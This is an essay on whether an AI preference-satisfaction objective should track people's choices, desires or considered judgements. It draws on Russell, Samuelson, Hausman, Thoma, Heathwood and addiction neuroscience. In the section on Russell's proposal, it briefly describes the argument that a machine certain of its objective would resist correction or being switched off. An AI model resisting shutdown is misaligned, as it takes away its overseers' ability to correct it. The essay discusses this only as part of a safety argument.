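# Which concept of preference an AI objective should track: choice, desire or considered valuation

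## What would it mean for an AI to satisfy preferences?

A preference-satisfaction objective for an AI system scores outcomes by how far they satisfy the preferences of one or more people. Economists and philosophers had long used preference satisfaction to measure how well people's lives go. Some AI researchers adopted the idea because designers who write down a fixed goal in advance tend to leave out something that matters. The philosopher Iason Gabriel lists preferences as only one of the possible alignment targets, but much of the field works with them. However, "preference" can mean what a person chooses, what a person feels drawn to, or what a person judges to be better. These usually agree, but an objective needs a definition of preference that covers the cases where they don't.

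Ana is in bed at midnight, watching short video clips on her phone. She has to get up at half past six. Each time a clip ends she starts another, so she is choosing to keep watching. She feels a pull towards the next clip and none towards putting the phone down. But while she is watching, she also thinks she should stop and sleep. Her phone runs an AI assistant whose only goal is to satisfy her preferences. Should it load the next clip, close the app or put a question on the screen?

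If Ana's preference is what she chooses or what she desires, the assistant should load the clip. If her preference is what she judges better, the assistant has at least some reason to help her stop. More facts about Ana would not settle which concept to use, since all three descriptions of her are already true. She judges at midnight that she should sleep, so the conflict is not between what she prefers tonight and what she will prefer tomorrow morning. Whether the assistant may act on that judgement without her permission is a separate question, and asking her might be the best option whichever concept is used.

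### Orderings and utility functions

The formal vocabulary is the same whichever answer is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and ranks one thing against another. The word "evaluation" already favours one of the answers about Ana, but the logic does not depend on it. The basic relation is weak preference, written x ≽ y, which means that x is at least as good as y in the person's view. A person strictly prefers x to y when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold.

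In most of economics, a preference ordering must meet two further conditions. It must be complete, meaning that for any two options, at least one is weakly preferred to the other. It must also be transitive, meaning that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

A utility function represents such an ordering by assigning each option x a number u(x), so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. With finitely many options, we can build one by giving each option a score equal to the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If Ana judges it best to sleep now, second best to watch one more clip and then sleep, and worst to watch until two, these options score 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 100, 7 and 0 would represent the same ordering, because only their order matters here. The size of the gaps starts to matter when the options include gambles. A person whose preferences over gambles meet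 some extra conditions can be modelled as maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If someone strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent their preferences, because u(A) would have to be larger than itself.

This construction leaves open what the relation ≽ stands for. If we rank Ana's options by how strongly she feels drawn to each at midnight, the scores may well be reversed, to 1, 2 and 3, but the construction still works. "Utility" here means only a numerical description of the ordering, whereas many earlier economists used the word for an amount of pleasure.

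### How a system gets an objective from preference data

A recommender system selects the next clip, post or product to show. Designers commonly train it on engagement, meaning behaviour a platform can count, such as clicks, replies and time spent. The system learns to predict how much engagement each item will draw from a given user and ranks items by that prediction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that social media companies design their feeds to maximise click-through because clicks bring in revenue. In another interview with Russell, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, the host gave viewing time as a typical measure for YouTube.

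*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method for chatbots. A model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person (or, increasingly, another model) marks the one that better meets some criterion, such as helpfulness. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any response, and then adjust the chatbot so that its responses score higher. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

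A personal agent, which books, buys and arranges things for one person, can start from a general picture of what people tend to want and refine it as it learns about its user, for example that they take the aisle seat or are vegan. In more formal designs, the agent holds a probability distribution over the utility functions its user might have, updates it as the user acts, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

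### Russell's proposal

The best-known argument for building AI around preferences is Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell criticises what the book calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimises it. Russell argues that outside games and puzzles, people can almost never specify their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine pursuing a slightly wrong objective may resist correction. A later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates the book's three principles for developers: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

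Most of the safety argument depends on the machine's uncertainty about what its user prefers. A machine that treats its objective as fully known has no reason to ask permission, and being switched off would only stop it from reaching its goal. If the user of an uncertain machine reaches for the off switch, the machine can infer that the user probably expects its next action to be bad. Under suitable assumptions, it then does better by the user's own preferences if it lets itself be switched off. With this design, Ana's assistant would have some reason to ask her before it did anything drastic.

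Both "preferences" and "behaviour" are very broad here. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the relevant preferences as being over "lotteries over complete futures", or gambles whose prizes are entire courses of events. A reader's summary of the book, *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, compares this to choosing between films of each life you might lead, from start to finish. Ana would compare a film in which she watches until two, with all that follows from it, with one in which she sleeps. Russell counts as behaviour not only ordinary choices but also inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and even social structures.

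The film comparison is hard to apply in practice, as the same summary points out. Nobody can take in all the lives open to them, so any real system has to compare simplified versions, and someone has to decide what to leave out. The comparison is still useful because it separates a passing want, such as a wish for coffee, from the larger structure of preferences that the want is a small part of. Russell's example in the Future of Life Institute interview is a request for coffee at a desert petrol station that has none, 250 miles from the nearest town. A sensible machine would offer tea rather than set off across the desert to find coffee, as it would if it took the request as its whole objective.

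### Target and evidence

The coffee request is evidence about what the person prefers, not a goal the machine should satisfy regardless of the consequences. Every preference-satisfaction objective needs this distinction between the target, which is what the objective is meant to satisfy, and the evidence, which is the data the system uses to estimate the target.

The distinction is easy to lose in practice. Suppose a platform makes its stop button harder to find and viewing time goes up. The change is an improvement if viewing time is the target. But if viewing time is only evidence of what users prefer, the change has improved nothing and has made the evidence less reliable, since some of the extra minutes come from people looking for the button.

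Russell firmly distinguishes what people choose from what they prefer. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he wanted to win but could not find the moves. An observer who assumed that people always do what best serves their preferences would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. Russell gives weakness of will and loss of temper as other reasons why behaviour can misrepresent preference, and concludes that a machine needs some account of human psychology to interpret behaviour correctly.

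A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the assistant's conclusion depends on that account. Suppose Ana's assistant initially thinks it equally likely that she prefers to keep watching and that she prefers to sleep. She then starts another clip. If the assistant assumes that people do what they prefer 95% of the time, it should now be 95% confident that she prefers to watch. Suppose it instead assumes that people in her situation start another clip 90% of the time when they prefer watching and 70% of the time when they prefer sleep. The same click should then raise its confidence to only about 56%.

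If preferring something simply means choosing it, then Ana, who is watching, prefers to watch, and she cannot prefer sleep while 70% of the way through another clip. The second hypothesis makes sense only if her preference is something other than what she is doing now, perhaps what she would choose in better conditions, what she feels, or what she thinks best. Russell's design relies heavily on uncertainty about preferences, which presupposes a definition of preference, because an assistant cannot be uncertain about a quantity that nobody has defined.

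Russell's remarks about chess players and weak wills rule out the answer that the target is whatever people actually do, but they leave a good deal open. According to the reader's summary, Russell uses "preference" as an economist would, to mean whatever a person would rather choose. But nobody ever chooses between two films of a whole life, and it is not obvious how making that choice would differ from judging one of the lives to be better.

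The distinction also means that some arguments about preference are really about which data to use. Someone can hold that the target is a person's judgement and still think that purchases are better evidence of it than survey answers. Even if choices are the best data available, it does not follow that the system should satisfy them.

### Three accounts of the target

On the choice account, also called revealed preference, to prefer x to y is to choose x, or to be disposed to choose x, when both are available. The economist Paul Samuelson stated it especially explicitly in 1938, when he proposed defining preferences by choices and leaving out mental states. On this account, Ana prefers the next clip to sleep because she picks it when she could sleep instead.

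On the desire account, to prefer x to y is to be more strongly drawn to x, for example by an urge, craving or attraction. Ana again prefers the next clip, this time because she is more strongly drawn to it. If her battery died and she went to sleep, she would still be drawn to the clip, so on this account she would still prefer it.

The valuation account, which some writers call belief-based, identifies preferring x to y with judging x better than y. On this account, Ana prefers sleep and is failing to act on her preference. Her judgement might be hasty or misinformed, so a refined version of the account uses her considered valuation, which is the judgement she holds, or would hold, about what is better after informed reflection. Both kinds of judgement differ from a stated preference, which is what a person reports in a survey, rating or instruction. If Ana types "I really should stop",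 that is evidence of what she judges better, but she might also be typing it because her sister keeps telling her so.

### What alignment researchers assume

Researchers who train systems on preference data could in principle say which of these they mean. Smart and colleagues studied the related question of what alignment researchers mean by the "human values" they want AI to agree with. They started with four heavily cited papers on training models from human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citation count, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and scored it on 13 questions, such as whether it defines value and whether it treats values as revealed preferences or as prescribed principles.

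By one count, 79% of the papers surveyed neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% work from principles. Some form of utility maximisation appears in 87%.

The second of these figures is more reliable than the first. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement between annotators of around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average nearer 70%. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. On preferences versus principles they agreed 85.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. The sample also favours the result, because researchers who cite the founding papers on human feedback are more likely than other alignment researchers to work with preferences. The 82% figure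 therefore describes that tradition and is probably too high for the field as a whole.

Even within that tradition, the survey does not distinguish the three accounts, because its scoring scheme has only one category for preferences, described as measured from behavioural decisions. That category covers both a click and a paid rater's verdict that one answer is more helpful than another. A rater who marks the left-hand response has chosen it. She may also have liked it more, or judged it better, or both, but the reward model trains on the same mark whether or not she did.

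## Do choices reveal or define what people prefer?

Most of the data that preference-trained systems learn from consists of choices, such as a rater's mark, a click or a purchase. If preferring something just is choosing it, this data directly records the preferences these systems should satisfy. Many economists have held some version of that view since Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938. Most philosophers of economics reject it, though a few have recently defended it.

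### Samuelson's programme

Economists once explained purchases by the pleasure buyers expected from them. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that economists should use rankings instead. By the 1930s they largely did, but they still thought of a ranking as something in the buyer's mind. Samuelson wanted to avoid referring to the mind at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his proposal to "start anew", "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

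Samuelson replaced utility with a condition now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, which anyone can check against a record of prices and purchases. As Vredenburgh (2023) states it in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, a shopper who buys bundle B when bundle C is available must buy C only when B is unavailable.

Suppose Ben spends £10 a week on coffees and sandwiches. In week one a coffee costs £1 and a sandwich £2. In week two the prices swap, and he buys four coffees and two sandwiches. Whether he satisfies the axiom depends on what he bought in week one.

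| Week-one purchase | Its cost at week-two prices | Cost of the week-two purchase at week-one prices | Weak axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 coffees, 2 sandwiches | £14 | £8 | Holds |
| 2 coffees, 4 sandwiches | £8 | £8 | Fails |

If Ben bought six coffees and two sandwiches in week one, he passed over the four-coffee bundle when he could afford it and bought it only when the six-coffee bundle had become too expensive. A ranking that puts the six-coffee bundle above the four-coffee bundle fits both weeks. If he instead bought two coffees and four sandwiches in week one, he could afford both bundles in both weeks and picked a different one each time, so no fixed ranking can put one above the other. Indifference doesn't explain his choices either if he would like more of either item, because each week the bundle he turned down would have left him £2 for extras.

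We can't tell from a failure of the axiom alone why it occurred. Ben may have stopped liking sandwiches, or had a guest in week one. Some failures are not mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer has taught the visitor something about the host. We can restore consistency by describing the options more finely, so that tea with a host who offers cocaine counts as a different option from tea with one who doesn't, but then the description depends on what the visitor has noticed.

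Samuelson wrote in the same year, in a passage that Wong quotes, that the new starting point yielded "all the elements of the previous analysis", but Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that one consequence of utility theory was missing: once buyers are compensated for lost purchasing power, a small rise in the price of tea must change the demand for coffee by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes the demand for tea. Samuelson doubted that this mattered. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker recovered it with a stronger axiom, which also rules out loops running through three or more bundles, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of observed choices. The programme began as an attempt to abolish utility, but it now gives economists their standard tools for fitting utility functions to observed choices and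 predicting new ones.

### What the utility function does and does not contain

According to the ordinal representation theorem, as Hausman (2023) states it in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, a continuous utility function represents a person's preferences if they are complete and transitive and meet some further technical conditions.

The technical conditions are needed because a ranking can be complete and transitive without any utility function representing it. For example, someone might always take the safer of two homes, however small the difference, and look at the rent only to break ties. If safety and rent can both vary continuously, no utility function represents this ranking, because each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line, and there are more levels than separate stretches.

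Where a utility function exists, only the order of its numbers matters, so an assistant that has to weigh Ben's wishes against his flatmate's cannot get the weights from ordinal utilities alone. The theorem also does not show that real people meet its conditions. Hausman thinks nobody meets them over the full range of possible options, since a complete and transitive ranking of every option would be a remarkable intellectual achievement. The conditions are a reasonable approximation in narrow cases, such as a buyer comparing a shortlist of cars.

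The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms (quoted in Hausman 2011, *Revealed-Preference Theory*). The theorem is compatible with that reading but does not require it, as with the two rankings of Ana's options.

### Three claims about choice

People who say that choices reveal preferences may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that choices are good evidence of what people prefer, perhaps better than what they say. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines a man who insists that he loves classical music but whose streaming account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. Most of us would believe the streaming data. Some economists go further and accept only choices as evidence. Both positions are about what counts as evidence of preferences, and they leave open which concept of preference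 an AI objective should track.

The choice account combines two further claims. One is the actual-choice claim, that preferring x is the same thing as choosing it. On this view, the man's listening record is his musical preference rather than evidence of it.

According to the hypothetical-choice claim, to prefer an option is to be disposed to choose it. This covers options a person has never encountered, and most current defenders have this version in mind. However, it gives a definite answer only once we specify the situation in which the person would choose. Ana, awake at midnight watching clips, lets the next one play when it loads automatically, but she might not if she had to type its title first. What she is disposed to choose may therefore depend on how the clip is offered.

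### Sen's two meanings

In a 1977 article quoted by Hausman, the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that the ordinary use of "prefer" allows us to identify preferring something with being better off with it, while it is "not quite unnatural" to define "preferred" as "chosen". Sen charged that economists slide between these two meanings. When Ana chooses the clip, they infer that she prefers it, which is true by definition if "prefers" means "chooses". They then infer that she is better off with it, which is plausible only if "prefers" means something else. The conclusion that her choice made her better off seems to follow from the logic of preference, though nobody has offered evidence for it.

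Preference as choice can differ from preference as advantage because people choose for reasons other than their own advantage, including their commitments. Hausman's example is Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win the Senate but is rightly convinced that the result will not affect her own interests. Sen and Hausman draw different lessons from such cases. According to *Taking Preferences Seriously*, Decancq's review of Hausman's earlier book, Sen wants to keep several concepts of preference and stop people confusing them, whereas Hausman wants a single concept that is neither advantage nor choice.

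Sen's point does not show that the choice account is false, because someone can define preference as choice and refuse to draw conclusions about welfare. But doing so removes the usual reason for building a preference-satisfaction objective. If "satisfying Ana's preferences" means only "bringing about what she chooses", a developer who says the system benefits her needs a separate argument. Economists who build welfare measures out of choices have tried to supply one.

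### Hausman's case against choice as a definition

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued for more than two decades that choice cannot define preference, despite what economists say they are doing. His best-known argument is that two people with different beliefs can make the same choice while having opposite preferences. In a case he takes from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. We therefore need to know what a person believed to infer their preference from their choice, which would be unnecessary if preference were nothing but choice.

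Decancq, an economist, doubts that this matters much in practice, because most empirical work deals with situations in which beliefs stay fixed. That is a fair reply about the demand for bread, where shoppers know what is on the shelf, but it is less convincing for software. A person who has never found the setting that limits late-night viewing can't choose it, and a system that inferred a preference for unlimited viewing would repeat the mistake about Tony.

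Another argument comes from game theory, which assigns utilities to outcomes that no single player chooses. Suppose Ana picks which side of town to eat on, and Ben then picks the restaurant. The north side has Thai and pizza, and the south side has sushi and burgers. Ana never chooses between Thai and pizza, but whether she should go north depends on how much she likes each and which one she expects Ben to pick. If she goes north, Ben never chooses between sushi and burgers either, although Ana's decision depended on what he would have chosen. On the actual-choice claim, neither of them has the preferences used in the analysis. Voting is similar, since people vote because of who they want to win, but no individual voter chooses the winner.

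A defender of hypothetical choice can reply that Ana prefers Thai to pizza if she would pick Thai when the decision was hers. The argument from games therefore mainly undermines the claim about actual choice. The hypothetical version fails only if there is a separate problem with hypothetical choice itself, and Hausman believes there is one.

Hausman's last objection is that preferences defined by choices cannot explain those choices. If "David preferred x" only means that he chose x, it doesn't tell us why he chose it. Some defenders of revealed preference accept this. Ken Binmore, whom Vredenburgh quotes, calls it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to say that someone chooses an option because its utility is higher, since the higher number only records the choice. Hausman holds, however, that economists do explain actions by citing what people think will happen and how they rank the possible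 consequences, and that they could not do so if preferences were only among the actions themselves.

Beck, who sides with Hausman overall, notes that this argument can also be used against Hausman. Hausman takes a preference to be an overall ranking that already includes everything relevant to the choice apart from beliefs and constraints. On that view, too, it is close to true by definition that people choose what they prefer, so citing a preference does little to explain a single choice. Beck answers that preferences explain patterns of choices, because a utility function that fits hundreds of a person's choices rules out many hypotheses about what is producing them.

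### The defences by Thoma and Vredenburgh

Johanna Thoma, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics, accepts that beliefs matter. But in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma replies that the argument from belief establishes only a "limited mentalism", in which economists must take account of what people believe when they describe the options, but can still treat preference as choice among the options so described. According to Beck, the description must be consistent with what the person believes about the available actions, and must include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change what the person chooses. On this account, Tony chose from a list that did not include Vesuvio, so his choice of Napoli revealed nothing about how he ranks the two.

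Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues against treating decision-theoretic preferences as mental states. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste and tea on another to keep calm for a meeting. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices are inconsistent. To model them, we need options such as "coffee on a day with no meeting, when there is enough left for my flatmate". But people explain their choices by broad attitudes, such as liking coffee or wanting to stay calm, and have usually formed no attitude to the long, detailed options that the theory requires. Treating decision-theoretic preferences as mental states therefore means attributing to people many states that there is little reason to think they have. A behavioural reading avoids this, and we can still infer the broad attitudes from the pattern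 of choices.

Thoma also sees an advantage in leaving the causes of choice unspecified. Some choices come from long deliberation, others from habit, impulse or a sense of obligation, and psychologists disagree about how each of these works. A theory of consistent choice can cover them all, and researchers have even applied it to rats and pigeons.

Kate Vredenburgh responds to the complaint about explanation in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019). She argues that a good explanation can work by unifying, so we can understand a choice by seeing how it fits with the person's other choices. The 2023 paper makes the bolder claim that preferences understood as behavioural dispositions can be causes. Its main example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which members of two groups occupy squares on a grid. Each member stays put if the share of neighbours from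 its own group meets a threshold, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square where it does. When the groups are roughly equal in size and have the same threshold, a threshold below one third leaves a random pattern, while one above a third produces segregation.

The threshold is only a rule of behaviour. Some households might follow it out of racism, and others because they like a mixed area but want a minimum number of neighbours from their own group. The pattern is the same under either motive but would change if the rule did, so Vredenburgh concludes that the behavioural preference is the better explanation.

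This works for neighbourhoods, but it helps a personal assistant much less. Vredenburgh allows that facts about a person's psychology often explain more about their choice of a particular option, partly because their reasons can also explain choices among new options. An assistant serving Ana nearly always has to understand individual choices like these. To work out what she would want from an app she has never opened, it helps to know whether she watches clips because they amuse her or because she dreads tomorrow.

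### Hausman's reply

Hausman answers both of Thoma's points. He argues that treating preferences as independent of context is an idealisation, and that it suits choices no better than it suits mental states. Observers can see only that Thoma chooses coffee one day and tea the next. Even after recording months of these choices, an observer will still wrongly predict what Thoma chooses on the morning she has a sore throat.

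Redescribing the options also means that we can no longer tell from behaviour alone what someone chose. Tony and Vincent walked into the same restaurant, but on Thoma's proposal they made different choices, because one chose Napoli when he could have had Vesuvio and the other chose it when he thought he could not. To know what each of them chose, we have to find out what they believe, and Hausman thinks we can do so only by making assumptions about what they want. Even when Amy says "I believe that P", we must assume that she is trying to tell the truth. Hausman grants that Thoma can leave the attribution of beliefs to other disciplines, but an AI assistant has to work out for itself whether Tony knows that Vesuvio is open.

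Beck raises a related objection. Thoma wants the description to include the features that would change the person's choice, but these are the features the person cares about, so the description still contains information about motives. This seems the weaker of the two objections, because an observer could in principle find those features by varying them one at a time and watching what the person does. The same method does not work for the person's beliefs.

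Hausman then asks whether Thoma means actual or hypothetical choice. He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it over bran flakes, he does not prefer it. If it means never having chosen bran flakes when toast was available, he does prefer toast, but by the same reasoning he also prefers bran flakes to toast. Hypothetical choice avoids both absurdities, but it is a prediction rather than a choice. The prediction is true because he is now disposed to take the toast if he comes to believe that both are available. In his view, a disposition that depends on belief like this is a mental preference.

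Whether that last step succeeds depends on what counts as mental. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) treats preferences as real but unobservable, like electrons. Dietrich and List are functionalists, who identify a preference with whatever inner state plays the right part in producing behaviour. Beck points out that this treats the mind as a black box, just as Thoma's view does. Vredenburgh objects that functionalism would attribute minds to things that seem not to have them. The two sides agree that people have stable dispositions to choose and that beliefs help to trigger them. Their remaining dispute has little bearing on which clip an assistant should play.

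### Which arguments count against choice as evidence?

The arguments from games and from triviality apply only to defining preference as choice. Nobody chooses between Thai and pizza in the restaurant game, but what Ana orders when she eats alone is still evidence of what she prefers. The bran-flakes problem also affects only the definition. If choices are treated as evidence, an observer who has no record of a choice can look for other evidence.

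The argument from belief, if sound, defeats the actual-choice claim outright, but it only weakens the case for using choices as evidence, and to a degree that varies. Suppose an assistant starts with a 50% probability that Tony prefers Napoli and a 50% probability that he prefers Vesuvio. If he knows both are open, he goes to his favourite 95% of the time, so seeing him at Napoli should raise the probability that he prefers it to 95%. Now suppose there is also a 40% chance, whichever he prefers, that he thinks Vesuvio is closed, in which case he is certain to go to Napoli. Seeing him there should then raise the probability to only about 69%. This evidence is weaker but still useful, and the assistant can strengthen it by telling Tony that Vesuvio is open and seeing where he goes.

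Sen's objection, by contrast, still allows choices to be evidence of preference. It casts doubt on them as evidence of welfare, because an assistant would also need some reason to think that the person was aiming at their own good and knew what would serve it.

### What the choice account offers an objective

Even so, the choice account has an advantage for anyone designing a preference-satisfaction objective, because choices are observable. A developer can log what people pick, predict what they will pick next, and quickly find out whether the prediction was right. An outside auditor with the same logs can repeat the test. The hypothetical version loses part of this advantage, because nobody can observe what Ana would have done at midnight if the clips had not started by themselves. But a developer can often create the situation and see what she does.

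The account also requires no theory of motives. A system that follows it does not have to decide whether Ana clicks out of enjoyment, boredom or habit, so it cannot get that wrong, but it still needs to know what she believes her options are. Hausman concedes to Guala that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in this broad behavioural sense. An assistant that works for a company's board could therefore have the same kind of objective as one that works for Ana.

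The view that choices define preferences has moral appeal because it respects what people do. A system that aims at something underlying Ana's choices may decide that she does not really want what she keeps picking. It may be wrong, and its developer may profit from the error. If her choices are the standard, the system has no grounds for overruling her. But we can respect a person's choices without thinking that they define her preferences. When Tony orders a pizza at Napoli, the waiter should bring it, even though Tony would rather be eating at Vesuvio. The duty to do as Tony asks limits what others may do to him based on their guesses about his preferences, and an assistant could observe the same limit however its objective defined preference.

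## Is a preference a felt desire?

Tony ate at Napoli while wishing he were at Vesuvio. On the desire account, that wish is his preference. This fits one ordinary use of "want" and explains how people's own choices can disappoint them. But people feel drawn to things in very different ways. A smoker craves a cigarette, a voter hopes that a candidate will win, and Ana's thumb moves towards the next clip almost by itself. An AI whose objective treated all of these alike would sometimes pursue things that do nobody any good.

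### Two senses of "want"

*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, regardless of why. In the genuine-attraction sense, they want only what appeals to them, so that they feel some enthusiasm for it and tend to view it with pleasure.

Heathwood borrows an example from Justin Gosling. Gosling has spent the morning working indoors and longs for a walk, but a note arrives from a melancholy acquaintance who relies on his company. With a sinking heart, he goes to sit with him instead. Gosling would say afterwards that he did not want to make the visit at all. A sceptic could answer that nobody forced him, so he must have wanted the visit more than the walk. Gosling and the sceptic are both right, because they are using "want" in different senses.

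Wanting something strongly also means something different in each sense. In the behavioural sense, strength depends on what the person would choose the thing over, and this probably yields only a ranking. In the sense of attraction, strength is how much the thing appeals to the person, which is harder to observe. Attraction also covers more than bodily urges, since a job offer can appeal to someone as much as a glass of water.

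Behavioural desire is close to what the hypothetical-choice claim calls preference, so Heathwood's case against counting it bears on that claim too. But he is asking which desires make a person's life go better when satisfied. He defends a desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, on which lives go well to the extent that people get what they want, and argues that only attractions count. If a preference-satisfaction objective is meant to benefit people, his argument is a reason for it to target attractions.

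### Four test cases

Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds off, out of habit and without enthusiasm. If satisfying a disposition benefits people, he gains something each time a radio comes on, and a shop full of silent radios could benefit him greatly. If people benefit only from getting what attracts them, he gains nothing. Quinn was arguing about reasons for action rather than well-being, but Heathwood's verdict that the man gets no benefit seems right.

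Derek Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which would become painful if you did not satisfy it within an hour. You would have plenty of the drug, and neither the injection nor its after-effects would be pleasant or unpleasant. If we count dispositions, the drug benefits you, because it adds a strong, satisfied desire to every day of your life. Parfit found this implausible and suggested counting people's preferences about their lives as a whole instead.

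If we count attractions, the answer depends on a detail that Parfit left open. If you would take the drug the way the radio man turns on radios, the addiction does you no good. But if the drug genuinely appealed to you each morning, Heathwood accepts that it would benefit you, even if you wished you were not addicted. He thinks that with no side effects, costs or worries about supply, the case is more like a friend introducing you to a new food you come to love.

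In another case, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You claim to be full and let your friend have it. The craving lasts all evening, but you never wish you had chosen differently. If we count dispositions, you did what you most wanted and so acted in your own interest. Most of us would say instead that you gave up something good for your friend's sake, which is the result we get if we count attractions. Heathwood adds that real cases are messier, because if you would have enjoyed watching your friend eat the slice and felt guilty eating it yourself, giving it away may have been best for you as well.

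In Heathwood's example, a smoker resolves to quit. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, but he never gives in because he knows they cause cancer. The month was excellent for him if we count dispositions, since he was always doing what he most wanted, but bad if we count attractions, since his craving went unsatisfied and not smoking held no real appeal. Heathwood means that the month was bad in itself, though it may still have been very good for him through its effects on his health decades later.

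Someone might reply that not smoking was only a means to staying healthy, and that a sensible theory would count only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood used to find this tempting but now doubts it. A father who badly wants to see A's on his son's report card seems better off when he sees them, even if he wants them only for what they lead to.

### An assistant for the smoker

Suppose the smoker has an AI assistant that can order cigarettes, and its objective is to satisfy his attractions. To see what it should do, we can use the simplest version of the desire theory, which Heathwood (2005) sets out in *The Problem of Defective Desires*. On this version, each desire's intensity is added to the value of a life if the desire is satisfied and subtracted if it is frustrated.

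Suppose, with invented numbers, that he loses 8 units for each waking hour of craving. At 16 waking hours a day, he loses 30 × 16 × 8 = 3,840 units in a month without cigarettes. Suppose also that quitting lowers his chance of a cancer by ten percentage points, and that he would lose 100,000 units in frustrated and lost desires if he got it. Quitting then prevents an average loss of 10,000 units, so an assistant that counts his whole life should help him quit. If its developers score it on the next 90 days, it should order the cigarettes.

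The short horizon is a fault in the design rather than in Heathwood's theory, which counts future desires. But a longer horizon would not solve the pizza case. In Heathwood's version nothing bad follows from eating the slice, so an assistant that maximised your satisfied attractions over your whole life would still try to get you to eat it. If it also counted your friend's attractions, it would have to work out which of you craved the slice more. Either way, it would give no weight to your decision to give the slice away, or to the fact that you never regretted it.

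This is awkward for the desire account of preference, though not for Heathwood's theory of well-being. Heathwood can say that you lost something by being generous without saying that you preferred to eat the slice. Most people would say that you preferred your friend to have it. Similarly, the smoker can truthfully say both that he had a terrible month and that he preferred it to a month of smoking.

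### "Wanting" without liking

Heathwood describes attraction as a pull towards something combined with pleasure in the prospect of it. Neuroscientists have found that the pull and the pleasure of getting the thing depend on different brain systems. Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the evidence, much of it from their own laboratories, in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. They use "wanting", in quotation marks, for a motivational pull that cues for a reward can trigger and that depends on the neurotransmitter dopamine. Unlike wanting in the everyday sense, it can occur without the person noticing. Liking is the pleasure of the reward itself.

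In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Testing this required a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal would work for food, so Berridge and colleagues used facial expressions. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. The researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two reward-related areas of rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily, but they showed normal signs of liking when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without making them show more liking for it.

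Some human evidence points the same way. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel and another for salt water. They said both buttons were giving them a placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Drugs for Parkinson's disease that directly stimulate dopamine receptors can produce strong new urges in up to 45% of patients, and these urges sometimes develop into compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients crave much more than their prescribed dose of another Parkinson's drug, L-dopa, without liking it any more than other patients do.

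Rats can even want something that hurts them. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, put rats in a chamber with an electrified rod and used laser light to stimulate neurons in the central amygdala whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed away. The stimulated rats kept coming back, taking an average of five shocks on the first day and eight on the third, though they flinched at each shock just as the controls did. They even climbed over an obstacle to reach the rod. Other rats received the same stimulation paired with either sugar or cocaine, and they pursued the paired reward and largely ignored the other.

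*Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025) provides evidence against the explanation that the rats enjoyed the stimulation enough to put up with the shocks. The stimulated rats averaged about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than two for controls. When they could earn the laser by itself, only about 60% of them worked for it, yet the others had still taken about 14 shocks a session to reach the rod. The attraction mostly disappeared on a day when the researchers turned the laser off, so the rats had not simply learned to value the rod.

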